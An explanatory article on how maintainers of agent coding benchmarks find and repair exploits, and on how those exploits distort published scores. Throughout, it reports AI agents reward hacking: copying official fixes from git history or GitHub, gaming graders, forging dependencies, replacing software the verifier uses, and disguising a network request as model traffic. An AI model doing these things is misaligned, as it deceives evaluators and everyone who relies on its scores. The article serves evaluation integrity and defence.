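# How benchmark maintainers respond to discovered exploits in agent evaluations

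## How an exploit gets into an agent benchmark score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out in a software environment, together with a program that grades the results. An agent is a language model that can run commands, read the output and choose its next step. Model developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people rely on those scores to judge what the model can do. Because a program does the grading, an agent can sometimes pass a task without showing the ability the task is meant to measure. Any way of doing this is an exploit. When someone discovers an exploit, the benchmark's maintainer (the group that publishes the tasks and controls the grading code and the official leaderboard) has to fix a benchmark whose earlier scores have already been published and used.

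### One task from start to published score

SWE-bench, a prominent coding benchmark, takes its tasks from public records of software projects. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (typically a user's bug report) and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. In August 2024, the SWE-bench team and OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked for clear descriptions and correct tests.

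In an invented task of this kind, a Python library for calendar files drops every event dated 29 February. A user files an issue, and weeks later a developer merges a dozen-line fix and adds two tests.

The agent gets the user's issue report as its instruction. As *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes, it works in a container (an isolated bundle of system files, installed packages and project code) with the repository restored to its state when the user filed the issue. Much of the work is finding where to edit. In the original set, repositories average 3,010 non-test files, while the reference fix, or gold patch, changes about 33 lines on average.

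The model reaches the container through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2%. A published score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

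When the agent stops, the benchmark's software applies its patch to the code and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests came with the developer's fix. They fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, and the agent has not seen them. The pass-to-pass tests check that whatever worked before still works. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as resolved only if every test passes. The tests and the program that reads their results make up the verifier. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, has a similar structure. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of its 89 tasks has an instruction, a container, a test suite and a reference solution. Its verifier grades the final state of the container instead of a patch. According to *MetaPI* (2026), the tests are added to the container only after the agent has finished, and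 the reward is 1 or 0.

Each attempt also produces a trajectory, a record of the agent's actions and observations, which normally doesn't affect the grade. Harbor, the framework behind current Terminal-Bench runs, lays out a task flow in which the verifier's reward contributes to the aggregate score and the trajectory is stored. Readers then see a leaderboard entry with one number. On SWE-bench's leaderboard, that number is the percentage of tasks resolved, and a mark identifies entries that the SWE-bench team ran or checked itself.

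SWE-bench was much less open to exploits in 2023. Models received a selection of files as text and wrote a patch, but they could not run commands, and the best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Models could not exploit the rest of the repository because they could not see it. Agents with a command line can read all of it, which is how SWE-bench came to leak finished fixes through git history, the repository's log of changes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) argues that parts of a benchmark that were harmless at its release can become exploitable as agents improve, so a benchmark needs upkeep for as long as people quote its scores.

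### Reward hacking, submitter cheating and task defects

A test suite checks the final state an agent produces, and mostly doesn't check how the agent reached it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this using a protocol P = {E, I, S, V}. E is the environment, I is the flow of information to the agent, S is the scoring function that assigns credit, and V is the mechanism that supplies evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. The program that most people call the verifier belongs mainly to S, despite its name. In this scheme, a score goes wrong when the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the result still counts as evidence of the intended ability. All three conditions are necessary, so a solution file left in the container doesn't affect any score if no agent opens it.

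The amount an exploit adds to a score can be measured as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An agent that passes a calendar task by a shortcut and fails it once the shortcut is removed has G = 1. In one set of paired comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Calculating G requires a second run or some other defensible baseline, and often neither is available.

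How a maintainer should respond depends on who or what caused the false grade. In reward hacking, the agent caused it. For example, if the container for the calendar task has an open internet connection, the agent could find the library's next release, which contains the fix, and pass the tests by copying the repaired function. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* sets the reward for such an attempt to 0 and leaves the rest of the submission standing. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divides this conduct into solution contamination, where the agent gets at information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. In CAISI's logs of SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of attempts succeeded through solution contamination and at least 0.2% through grader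 gaming. Grader gaming reached 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities.

Submitter cheating is done by the people who run the agent and send in the result. For example, a start-up might ship its agent with a notes file that names the function to change for the leap-day bug, and the trajectory could then look like quick, honest work. Terminal-Bench treats it as cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or supplies task-specific information, and it removes the whole submission, as it has done with several entries. This is harsher than setting one attempt to zero, but it makes sense because once a submitter has tampered with the set-up, there is no longer reason to assume the other attempts are sound. Hamin and Edelman, by contrast, use "cheating" for what the model does.

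A task defect can inflate a score without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose the developer's two tests for a fix to a calendar library cover only dates in 2024. An agent writes, in good faith, a patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year. The verifier accepts it, although the library will now allow events on 29 February 2100, which will not exist. Real defects can be cruder. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that the verifier in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepted the answer "45 + 8 minutes" for a route that takes 63 minutes.

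Defects can also cause correct work to fail. Brand and Denain describe an issue that reports a problem with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. Reading the task strictly, they counted it as invalid. In June 2025 they estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their analysis, still gives that estimate on its page for the benchmark, now under the label "Flawed". Fixing defects can raise scores as well as lower them, whereas closing a shortcut should mostly lower them.

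In practice, the kinds of fault overlap. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to provoke reward hacking, found that 9 of its 154 problems had tests that contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Reward hacking was much more common on those 9, and on some of them an agent had almost no other way to pass. Luo and colleagues handle the overlap with two categories. They call any accepted attempt that lacks a real solution an unearned pass, whatever the cause. They report a reward-hacking violation only when the trajectory shows a concrete mechanism, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one of their cases, an agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing file the task specified, and the verifier accepted the work. This was an unearned pass caused by a weak verifier, with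 no sign that the agent was trying to cheat.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that a flawed reward calls for a change in what earns credit, while an environment with too few constraints calls for a change in what the agent can reach. The paper concedes that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. Still, tightening the tests on the calendar task would not stop an agent from copying the official fix, since the official fix passes every correct test.

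### Who controls which copy

The maintainer controls the tasks, the grading code and the official leaderboard, but on both benchmarks submitters can run the agent on their own machines and send in the output. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) noted that SWE-bench did not require submitters to disclose how they had obtained their results.

Model developers also run their own copies of the benchmark and publish the scores in their own reports, often without submitting to the official leaderboard. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI's GPT-5 score is based on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet score on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on the developers' systems. Anthropic used all 500 for later releases.

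Independent evaluators add further variants. Epoch AI runs 484 tasks in containers without network access and removes all git history after the date of the issue. CAISI ran the same benchmark with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its staff found no clear preferred configuration in the benchmark's documentation, so they learned of the difference from other evaluators' published transcripts.

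Toolkits also distribute copies of benchmarks. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified* page tells users to install one fixed version of the SWE-bench software, and Terminal-Bench's *News* records that its registry began distributing SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. When a maintainer corrects a container or a test, the correction reaches the official board and whoever chooses to update. It does not reach a score in a developer's launch post or an evaluator who built containers from an earlier release. An evaluator's private fix does not reach the official board either.

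### What makes two scores comparable

Two scores are comparable when the difference between them comes from the systems tested and not from a change in the test. Both systems must have had the same tasks, the same access during the run (files, network, tools, time), and the same grading rule.

Published comparisons often fail to meet these conditions, even when no exploit is involved. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent five hours for every attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and compared the averages with official leaderboard results, whereas Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard*, written for the first version, required the default time limits. Comparing models alone also requires a fixed scaffold. SWE-bench has a separate view for this, in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold, but warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of that scaffold are "not necessarily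 comparable".

Almost every repair breaks at least one of the conditions. Cutting off the internet or stripping the git history changes the access. It can also hurt agents that aren't exploiting anything, because the most common use of the internet in CAISI's evaluations was to install software packages. Correcting a test changes the grading rule. Withdrawing faulty tasks changes the task set, and the effect on a score depends on which tasks are removed. Suppose two agents each pass 300 of 500 tasks, or 60%, and the maintainer withdraws 50 defective ones. If the first agent had passed 10 of those and the second had passed 40, the first agent's score rises to 290/450, or 64.4%, and the second's falls to 260/450, or 57.8%. The two agents were tied and are now almost seven points apart, though neither has changed.

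Correcting a benchmark sometimes changes scores only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that excluding its 16 unreliable tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it found a change of 0.1 for GPT-5 Mini. Repairing something that no agent ever touched should not change scores at all. But nobody knows how much a flaw matters until someone has checked. Until then, leaving it in place keeps new scores comparable with old ones even though both are wrong, while repairing it produces more accurate scores that can't be compared with earlier ones.

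Continuity is also less valuable than it seems when a benchmark can be exploited. Two agents can meet all three conditions and still differ mainly in how readily they take shortcuts. Luo and colleagues examined 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and its later model Fable 5 had both passed. They confirmed reward hacking on 24% of the tasks for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, on a smaller set of 36 tasks. The runs did not all have the same access conditions, so the figures describe those runs more than the models. Still, they show that an unrepaired flaw does not necessarily inflate every score by the same amount, so it can make the ranking wrong as well as the scores.

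Maintainers who learn of an exploit first have to work out which published scores it affected, mainly from stored trajectories. They then have to close the gap and test the fix. They can re-score old results (change the grade of a stored attempt without running the agent again), remove them or flag them. If the faults go deep enough, they may release a corrected version or a verified subset, and they then need a way to relate the new scores to the old, such as re-running a few models on both versions. They also have to tell the people who hold other copies of the benchmark. If repair no longer seems worthwhile, they can withdraw the benchmark instead.

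## Finding out which published scores are affected

After someone reports an exploit, the maintainer's first job is to work out the most it could have changed any published score. If the maintainer can show that no score moved by more than, say, half a point, the old results can stand while the maintainer repairs the benchmark. Otherwise, every entry on the leaderboard is in doubt, including those of agents that never used the exploit.

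A score doesn't show whether the agent earned it, so maintainers have to look for evidence in stored trajectories. They also need a rule for what counts as an unearned pass and a denominator: all attempts, all passes, or only the tasks that every compared model passed. SWE-bench's maintainers had the trajectories when they faced this problem in 2025, but they don't seem to have finished counting the unearned passes.

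### The SWE-bench git-history flaw

In September 2025, a public issue in SWE-bench's code repository showed that agents could read fixes written after the bug reports they were working on. Git stores every recorded change, or commit, and restoring a project's files to an earlier state doesn't delete the later commits. Some containers still held them, including the commit with the official fix, so an agent that searched the full history could copy it. In one trajectory, an agent working on an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool, noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

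The SWE-bench team had code for removing later history and had believed it was sufficient. Team members called the flaw an ordinary bug, patched it and began rolling out new containers. One of them wrote that the flaw had affected only a "tiny fraction" of agents, and few of each agent's runs, and that the overall trends still held. Others on the team said they had read many trajectories without noticing the loophole, and that only the more recent models seemed to use it.

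A reader objected that the team, in its own comment on the issue, described only "a quick preliminary search" and said it had no method for checking existing trajectories automatically. The reader was willing to believe that the effect was small, but said nobody had shown it and asked whether the team had confirmed it since then. The objection seems right, because a quick search that finds a few cases proves that the exploit is real but gives little indication of how many cases it missed.

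The team does not appear to have published a full count afterwards. It said it was building a web tool for browsing trajectories, with language-model inspection to look for possible cheating. It had also stored the logs and trajectories of leaderboard submissions in public, which CAISI credits with allowing community members to later assess the flaw's effect on the leaderboard. But in June 2026, SWE-bench's page for the Verified subset did not mention the flaw or any re-running, re-scoring or flagging of older entries because of it. As far as the public record shows, the old entries stayed up unchanged.

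These scores may not be inflated by much. CAISI searched the logs of its own runs from that period, which covered 498 tasks with one attempt per model. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had viewed some later commits, but never the official fix for the issue it was working on. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases, and the logs came from its own runs, not the leaderboard's. Still, "tiny fraction" was probably about right for most agents of mid-2025.

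Affected scores kept appearing after the patch. A few months later, the developer IQuestLab claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its model IQuest-Coder-V1. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a secondary review of the model, IQuestLab had used outdated container images that still exposed later commits. IQuestLab re-evaluated the model in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. In a footnote to *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain acknowledges that the coding-tool company Cursor also had older images, and adds that SWE-bench cleaned up git history further in early 2026. In July 2026, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reported SWE-bench Verified runs in which models had opened the human-written patch in the repository's history and implemented it verbatim.

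*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same flaw in SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that extends the format to other programming languages. The code that built its containers removed later history only from Python projects. For the other projects, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local copy of the history in place. *Claw-SWE-Bench* then ran eight models on the 300 tasks before and after a full clean-up. No model scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. To find out which scores a flaw has affected, a maintainer therefore has to check which other benchmarks use the same container-building code, as well as who still has old images.

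### Deciding which passes to count

The IQuest case also shows why the counting rule matters. Outside researchers found that the agent had looked through the commit history in 122 of 500 trajectories (24.4%), but the corrected score was 5.2 points lower, or 26 tasks. In some of those 122 trajectories, the agent may not have found the fix, may have failed anyway, or may have been able to solve the task without help.

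A rule based on commands is the easiest to apply. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids agents to use two git commands that display history. Where the experimenters could not disable the commands, they searched the trajectories afterwards and failed any successful run that contained either one. A text search can do this for thousands of runs and gives the same result every time. But developers often read a project's earlier commits to find out when a bug was introduced, and a command rule treats this the same as copying the fix. The rule would also be unfair to old leaderboard entries, whose submitters were not told to keep their agents away from the history.

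Under a content-based rule, whether a run is affected depends on what the agent read. CAISI's search distinguished the official fix from later commits in general. Without that distinction, it could not have reported that Opus 4 had seen later commits but not the official fix. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the user's bug report spells out the official patch, including the files to change. The paper calls using this information "arguably allowable", although it makes the tasks trivial. A maintainer could reasonably count those passes as earned and still want to withdraw the tasks.

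Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, the company that publishes SWE-Bench Pro, use the strictest rule, which also requires evidence of intent before they record a reward-hacking violation. Among 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex had passed, they confirmed violations on 2, or about 2%. They judged another 29 passes unearned but lacked the evidence to call them violations. Counting those as well brings the total to 30%. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, does not restrict cheating to breaches of explicit rules in the prompt. The broader count seems better for deciding whether a published score is too high, because an unearned pass raises the score by the same amount whatever the agent intended. The narrow count is more useful for comparing how models behave.

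Even a good rule for detecting an exploit in trajectories does not directly show how many points the exploit added to a score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro's public containers with copies from which only the later commits and development branches had been removed. Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, a loss of 6.87 points, or about 50 of the 731 tasks. But a search of its trajectories found it opening the commit with the official fix on only 4.67% of tasks, or about 34. The search may have missed other ways of reading the same fix, and some of the difference could be run-to-run noise. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, opening the fix on 5.33% of tasks but losing only 3.32 points.

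Jain's audit for Cursor has a much larger gap of this kind. A language-model auditor read 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which runs had passed. It classified 57% as having found the merged fix on the public web and 9% as having retrieved it from the git history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. The model originally scored 87.1%, and counting those passes as failures would reduce its score to about 32% (0.37 × 87.1). But when Jain ran the model again with the history removed and the network closed except for package registries, it scored 73.0%.

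So Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. The trajectory count shows how many passes fail to demonstrate ability, and the second run estimates how far the score overstates it. A maintainer with only stored trajectories can calculate only the first number. Cursor has some interest in the result because it makes a competing model and a private benchmark. However, its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Cursor no longer treats the higher score as reliable.

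### Scale AI's trajectory audit

Reading every trajectory by hand takes too long on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks and dozens of entries. CAISI built its search tool by starting with reviewer models that flagged too much, having people check the flags, and narrowing the instructions over several rounds. It found the models were poor at judging from a trajectory whether the attempt had passed, so it gave them the result. It also gave them the official solutions, which made them more reliable at spotting unintended ones.

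Luo and colleagues' September 2026 audit applies this approach on a much larger scale. It covers 3,810 passing trajectories from five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The trajectories fall into 29 cohorts, each consisting of one model's runs on one benchmark. A program first scans each trajectory for warning signs, such as use of git history, contact with outside hosts, or changes to files that the grader depends on. For git history, it also compares what the agent saw with what it submitted. The scan only supplies hints, and every trajectory goes on to the next stage regardless of the scan's results.

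A language model then reads the trajectory, the verifier's output and the submission, and labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. If the label is legitimate, a second model looks for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the label is unearned, the second model sees the verdict and its reasons and checks whether the cited evidence supports it. Where the two disagree, a different model decides. This changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases. A pass counts as legitimate unless a model finds evidence against it, so the procedure should err towards undercounting unearned passes.

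SWE-Bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 tasks on which the audit confirmed a violation. On matched tasks, the confirmed violation rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate similarly rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1.

These rates depend on judges that Luo and colleagues checked only lightly. Two of the authors labelled 39 trajectories themselves. Choosing between legitimate and unearned, they agreed on 34, or 87%, but their kappa was only 0.25. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

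κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person had assigned the same mix of labels at random. With p_o = 0.87 and κ = 0.25, p_e is about 0.83. The authors would have agreed on most of the sample by chance because nearly all the labels were the same.

One can work out which label it was, because Luo and colleagues report that the same author was always the harsher one and that kappa for the three-way label was 0.54. These figures fit only if the harsher author called 38 of the 39 passes unearned and the other called 33 unearned. Across the whole audit, only about 9% of passed tasks had an unearned pass, so the 39 trajectories were far from a typical sample. The judges matched the authors on all 31 trajectories where the authors agreed on the three-way label, which is some reassurance about the passes that the judges flag. But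 it is almost no evidence of how many unearned passes the judges miss, which a maintainer needs to know to set an upper limit.

Luo and colleagues also used existing runs, so whether an agent could reach the git history or the internet depended on the cohort. Scaffolds also differed, and on SWE-Bench Pro the Anthropic models in the table ran in Claude Code while the OpenAI models ran in SWE-agent. GPT-6 Astra's zero could mean that the model did not use the git history or that it could not reach it. Luo and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall in the latest models to better alignment. Their figures are good evidence that many SWE-Bench Pro passes were unearned, but they only weakly support comparisons of honesty between companies' models.

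### Choosing the denominator

The table uses counts from the audit to show how much the violation rate depends on the denominator. It divides the confirmed violations for three Anthropic models on SWE-Bench Pro by different totals.

| Denominator | Opus 4.7 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks attempted | 22 of 70 (31%) | 39 of 70 (56%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| All tasks the model passed | 22 of 66 (33%) | 39 of 52 (75%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
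| Tasks that Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both passed | 12 of 49 (24%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | – |
| Tasks that all three passed | – | 24 of 36 (67%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |

Corrected scores should be calculated over all tasks attempted, because published scores are. Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 tasks (74%), and Fable 5.1 passed 36 (51%). Excluding passes with a confirmed violation, Fable 5 drops to 13 of 70 (19%) and Fable 5.1 to 32 of 70 (46%). The correction moves the newer model from 23 points behind to 27 points ahead. As with Opus 4.8, the corrected figures are pessimistic, since Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the excluded tasks honestly.

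Dividing by passes instead shows how far a reader should trust any one pass. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because each model passes a different set of tasks and some tasks are easier to exploit. Opus 4.7's rate is 33% on everything it passed but 24% on the tasks it shares with Fable 5.

Restricting the comparison to shared tasks removes that difference but introduces another. When a model stops exploiting a task that it can't solve honestly, it fails the task, which then drops out of the denominator. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the 49 shared tasks than Fable 5 did, and Fable 5 had a violation on 12 of those 13. The published drop from 73% to 11% therefore compares Fable 5 on 49 tasks with Fable 5.1 on 36. Fable 5's rate on the same 36 tasks was 67%, so this selection explains only about 7 points of the drop.

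Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, while the other two models had one. The audit marks a task as a violation if any passing attempt contains one, so the extra attempts could raise Opus 4.7's violation rate, and the true rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the published one. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from 60% to 84%.

Another problem with the OpenAI figures is that GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 of their tasks, whereas Opus 4.6 scored 57% on the full benchmark in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. This suggests that the selection favoured tasks the two models had passed, so it would be a mistake to apply GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% to a score on all 731 tasks.

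Pooling results from several models can also mislead. In its SWE-bench Verified logs, CAISI found five successful cases of overfitting to the tests, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were 1.0% of o4-mini's 498 attempts, so a rate averaged over all the models would be too low for o4-mini and too high for the rest.

### What a small check can support, and for how long

A maintainer without an automatic method can still read a random sample. Suppose it reads 60 passes and finds no exploit. If a share p of all passes were unearned, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

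p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

At 95% confidence, the clean sample of 60 passes is still compatible with an exploit rate of up to about 5%. For an agent that passed 350 of 500 tasks, this would be 17 passes, or 3.4 points, which is enough to change the order of close entries. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean passes. These limits assume that the people reading the trajectories recognise every exploit. If they catch only half, the limit for 60 passes rises to nearly 10%. The zero for GPT-6 Astra has the same kind of limit. Luo and colleagues give an interval with an upper end of 3.85%, based on 96 passed tasks.

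The sample also has to match the claim. A maintainer who reads two passes from each of a leaderboard's 30 entries, or 60 in total, learns something about the leaderboard as a whole but very little about any one entry. If an agent exploited the flaw in half of its passes, there is a one-in-four chance that both sampled passes would be clean. To claim that a flaw affected only a few agents, a maintainer has to check each agent separately, which practically requires an automatic search.

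A careful count of stored runs can show that a flaw had little effect on those runs, but it may affect newer models more. Jain measured the gap between scores in the ordinary and closed environments for several models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gap was under 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 14.1 points for Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it was under 1 point and 9.1 points, respectively. A maintainer that had tested only Opus 4.6 could have correctly reported that the leak hardly mattered, but that would no longer have been true two releases later. The OpenAI models in the same tests generally had smaller gaps, so a model's release date isn't enough to predict how much the leak affects its score.

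The effect of an exploit on the same model's score can also vary with the set-up. Jain's figure of under 1 point for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro is well below the 6.87 points in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, even though Jain blocked access to the web as well as the git history. Differences in scaffold and prompt are the most likely explanation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher with the leak than without it when told to inspect the git history. Jain reports that models tried to exploit the benchmark more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. Effort settings also seem to matter, as the gap for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual ranged from 3.8 to 9.1 points across them.

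SWE-bench's maintainers had noticed in September 2025 that only recent models seemed to use the leak, which gave reason to expect that their estimate would soon be out of date. By the time of IQuest-Coder-V1, it no longer held for every new model run on the old containers. A statement that an exploit had little effect is therefore useful only if it says which models and scaffolds the check covered, which version of the containers they ran in, and how many passes someone examined.

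## Patching the environment and testing that the gap is closed

A maintainer who counts the affected passes also learns what kind of access the agents had. The repair must remove that access without preventing agents from solving the task legitimately. Repairs to SWE-Bench Pro are unusually well documented, and Scale AI and several other groups have tried to close its leaks.

### Removing later repository history

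Git keeps a commit as long as a branch, a tag or an internal log entry points to it. A clean-up therefore has to delete every pointer to work done after the task's starting point, then discard the commits that nothing points to. The software company Superconductor runs this kind of clean-up before agents start work on its benchmark. The agents keep the commits that led up to the starting point, so they can still compare versions and look up when a bug appeared.

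The leak stays open if the cleanup misses even one type of Git pointer. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that SWE-bench Multilingual cleaned up other branches, but its containers still held tags, which usually mark releases and could lead an agent to the fix.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that tracks how models perform on SWE-Bench Pro, hides the history instead of deleting it. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a build that moves the project's history to a hidden location and gives the agent a new repository with a single commit. The original history comes back only when the verifier runs. Hiding the whole history avoids the risk of missing a tag, but it also takes away the earlier history that an honest agent might want to read. The fix also remains in the container, where an agent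 that searched the whole file system might find it. CAIS warns that more powerful models may get around its patches. Deletion seems better wherever the verifier doesn't need the old commits.

### Restricting the network

Adams and colleagues at Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found that cleaning up the git history achieves little on its own. During a training run, the Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro had jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The agent had been reading fixes in the git history. After the team pruned the history, agents looked for the same projects on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, another code host and package registries, though not always successfully.

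A block list only stops agents from reaching the addresses that somebody thought to include. CAIS uses a block list of five GitHub addresses. The advantage is that agents can still install packages, but a package registry may also distribute later releases of the project that the agent is repairing. Jain's stricter harness for Cursor left the registries open, so it may have had the same gap.

The alternative is to block everything except a short list of permitted addresses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a new release of the benchmark with repaired tasks, does this in its "locked protocol", which combines a closed network with a second round of grading in a clean container. While the agent works, its container can reach only the address of the model that drives it. The team also disabled the web tools that some scaffolds run outside the container, because the container's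 network settings don't affect them.

Dan and colleagues looked at runs of Anthropic's Opus 5 with the network open to see what the lock prevented. The agent contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%), and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the task's own repository. The locked protocol stopped all of this and also blocked a request that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had disguised as traffic to the model's address.

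Open network access probably added little to Opus 5's score on these tasks. With the network locked, the model resolved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%), so internet access could have added at most 0.6 points. The fixes were public before these models were released, so the model may have solved some tasks from memory, which no network setting can prevent.

The effect can be much larger. On the original 731 tasks, one frontier model copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. Only 237 of those passes held up with GitHub blocked. If the model attempted every task, the copying was worth

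(351 − 237) / 731 = 15.6 percentage points.

Closing the network fairly also takes some work. Dan and colleagues keep it open during container setup and close it for the agent. They reopen it for the verifier because 32 tasks download dependencies during the tests. They also added facts about the environment to five instructions, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a dependency. Reopening the network for grading leaves a small gap, since code in the submitted patch then runs with internet access.

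Some benchmarks can't fully close the network. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task requires the agent to download a video from YouTube. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, limits network access to the model's address for 56 of its 69 tasks but leaves the public internet open for the other 13, in which an agent moves an old application to newer software. Adams and colleagues also argue that a benchmark should measure the ability to look things up. On a computer-graphics task, their agent found a related program on its author's website, as a good programmer might well have done. The program was helpful but not a direct copy of the task.

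If the network has to stay open, a maintainer can at least tell the agent what is forbidden. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt that forbade using online solutions to the specific task and copying from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the sentence reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Its effect depends on how well a model follows instructions. Because the agent has been told the rule, a maintainer can fairly fail an attempt that breaks it.

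### Keeping answers and tests out of the agent's reach

Answers can also leak from files that the maintainer put into the container. Dan and colleagues corrected 40 SWE-Bench Pro container images in an early round of repairs. The problems included leaked test files and fixtures, which are the sample data that tests read.

Zeng and colleagues attacked their own verifiers during development to find leaks of this kind. On a task about the Go programming language, a submission that did none of the intended work could read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. The verifier now runs submitted code under a restricted account that can't read those outputs or write to the file that holds the reward.

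File permissions don't help when a program can collect the answers while the verifier tests it. In another attack, an encryption function stored its outputs and returned them when it received the same inputs again. It appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call.

Protecting tests from edits is difficult because honest agents also change test files. SWE-Bench Pro used to rely on an instruction telling agents not to edit tests. The V2 verifier instead restores the test files before it adds the hidden tests. This also corrected some wrong failures. In 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the old verifier could not add the hidden tests because the agent had edited the same files. Restoring too many files would cause new errors because six of the official fixes change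 fixtures, so the team exempted those files.

### Grading the work in a fresh container

SWE-Bench Pro's original harness ran the verifier in the container that the agent had just used. The verifier restored test files but not installed programs, so an agent with control of the container could replace software the verifier depended on. Dan and colleagues describe a scripted agent that gets full marks by replacing one such program, without changing any source code. Under the locked protocol, they save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the container, run the verifier there and count only that grade.

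Closing the network made it more important to grade patches in a clean container. Some agents that could no longer download a dependency forged one outside their patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on 3 tasks, and Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling also forged a dependency. Every forgery passed in the agent's own container and failed in the clean one.

A clean container can't detect a forgery inside the patch, such as a new directory that imitates a missing library. Dan and colleagues check patches separately for signs of forgery, including large new directories and dependencies that point back into the patch. That check catches only the kinds of forgery they thought to look for.

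Clean grading takes more computing, and the two grades sometimes disagree. When they do, the team grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results. In a comparison of three scaffolds, however, the team graded each run only once, in the agent's own container. In 13 of those trials, the agent had rebuilt a software module with a different version of a program from the one the grader used, and the grader crashed. Dan and colleagues counted all 13 as failures, although grading in a fresh container might have avoided some of them.

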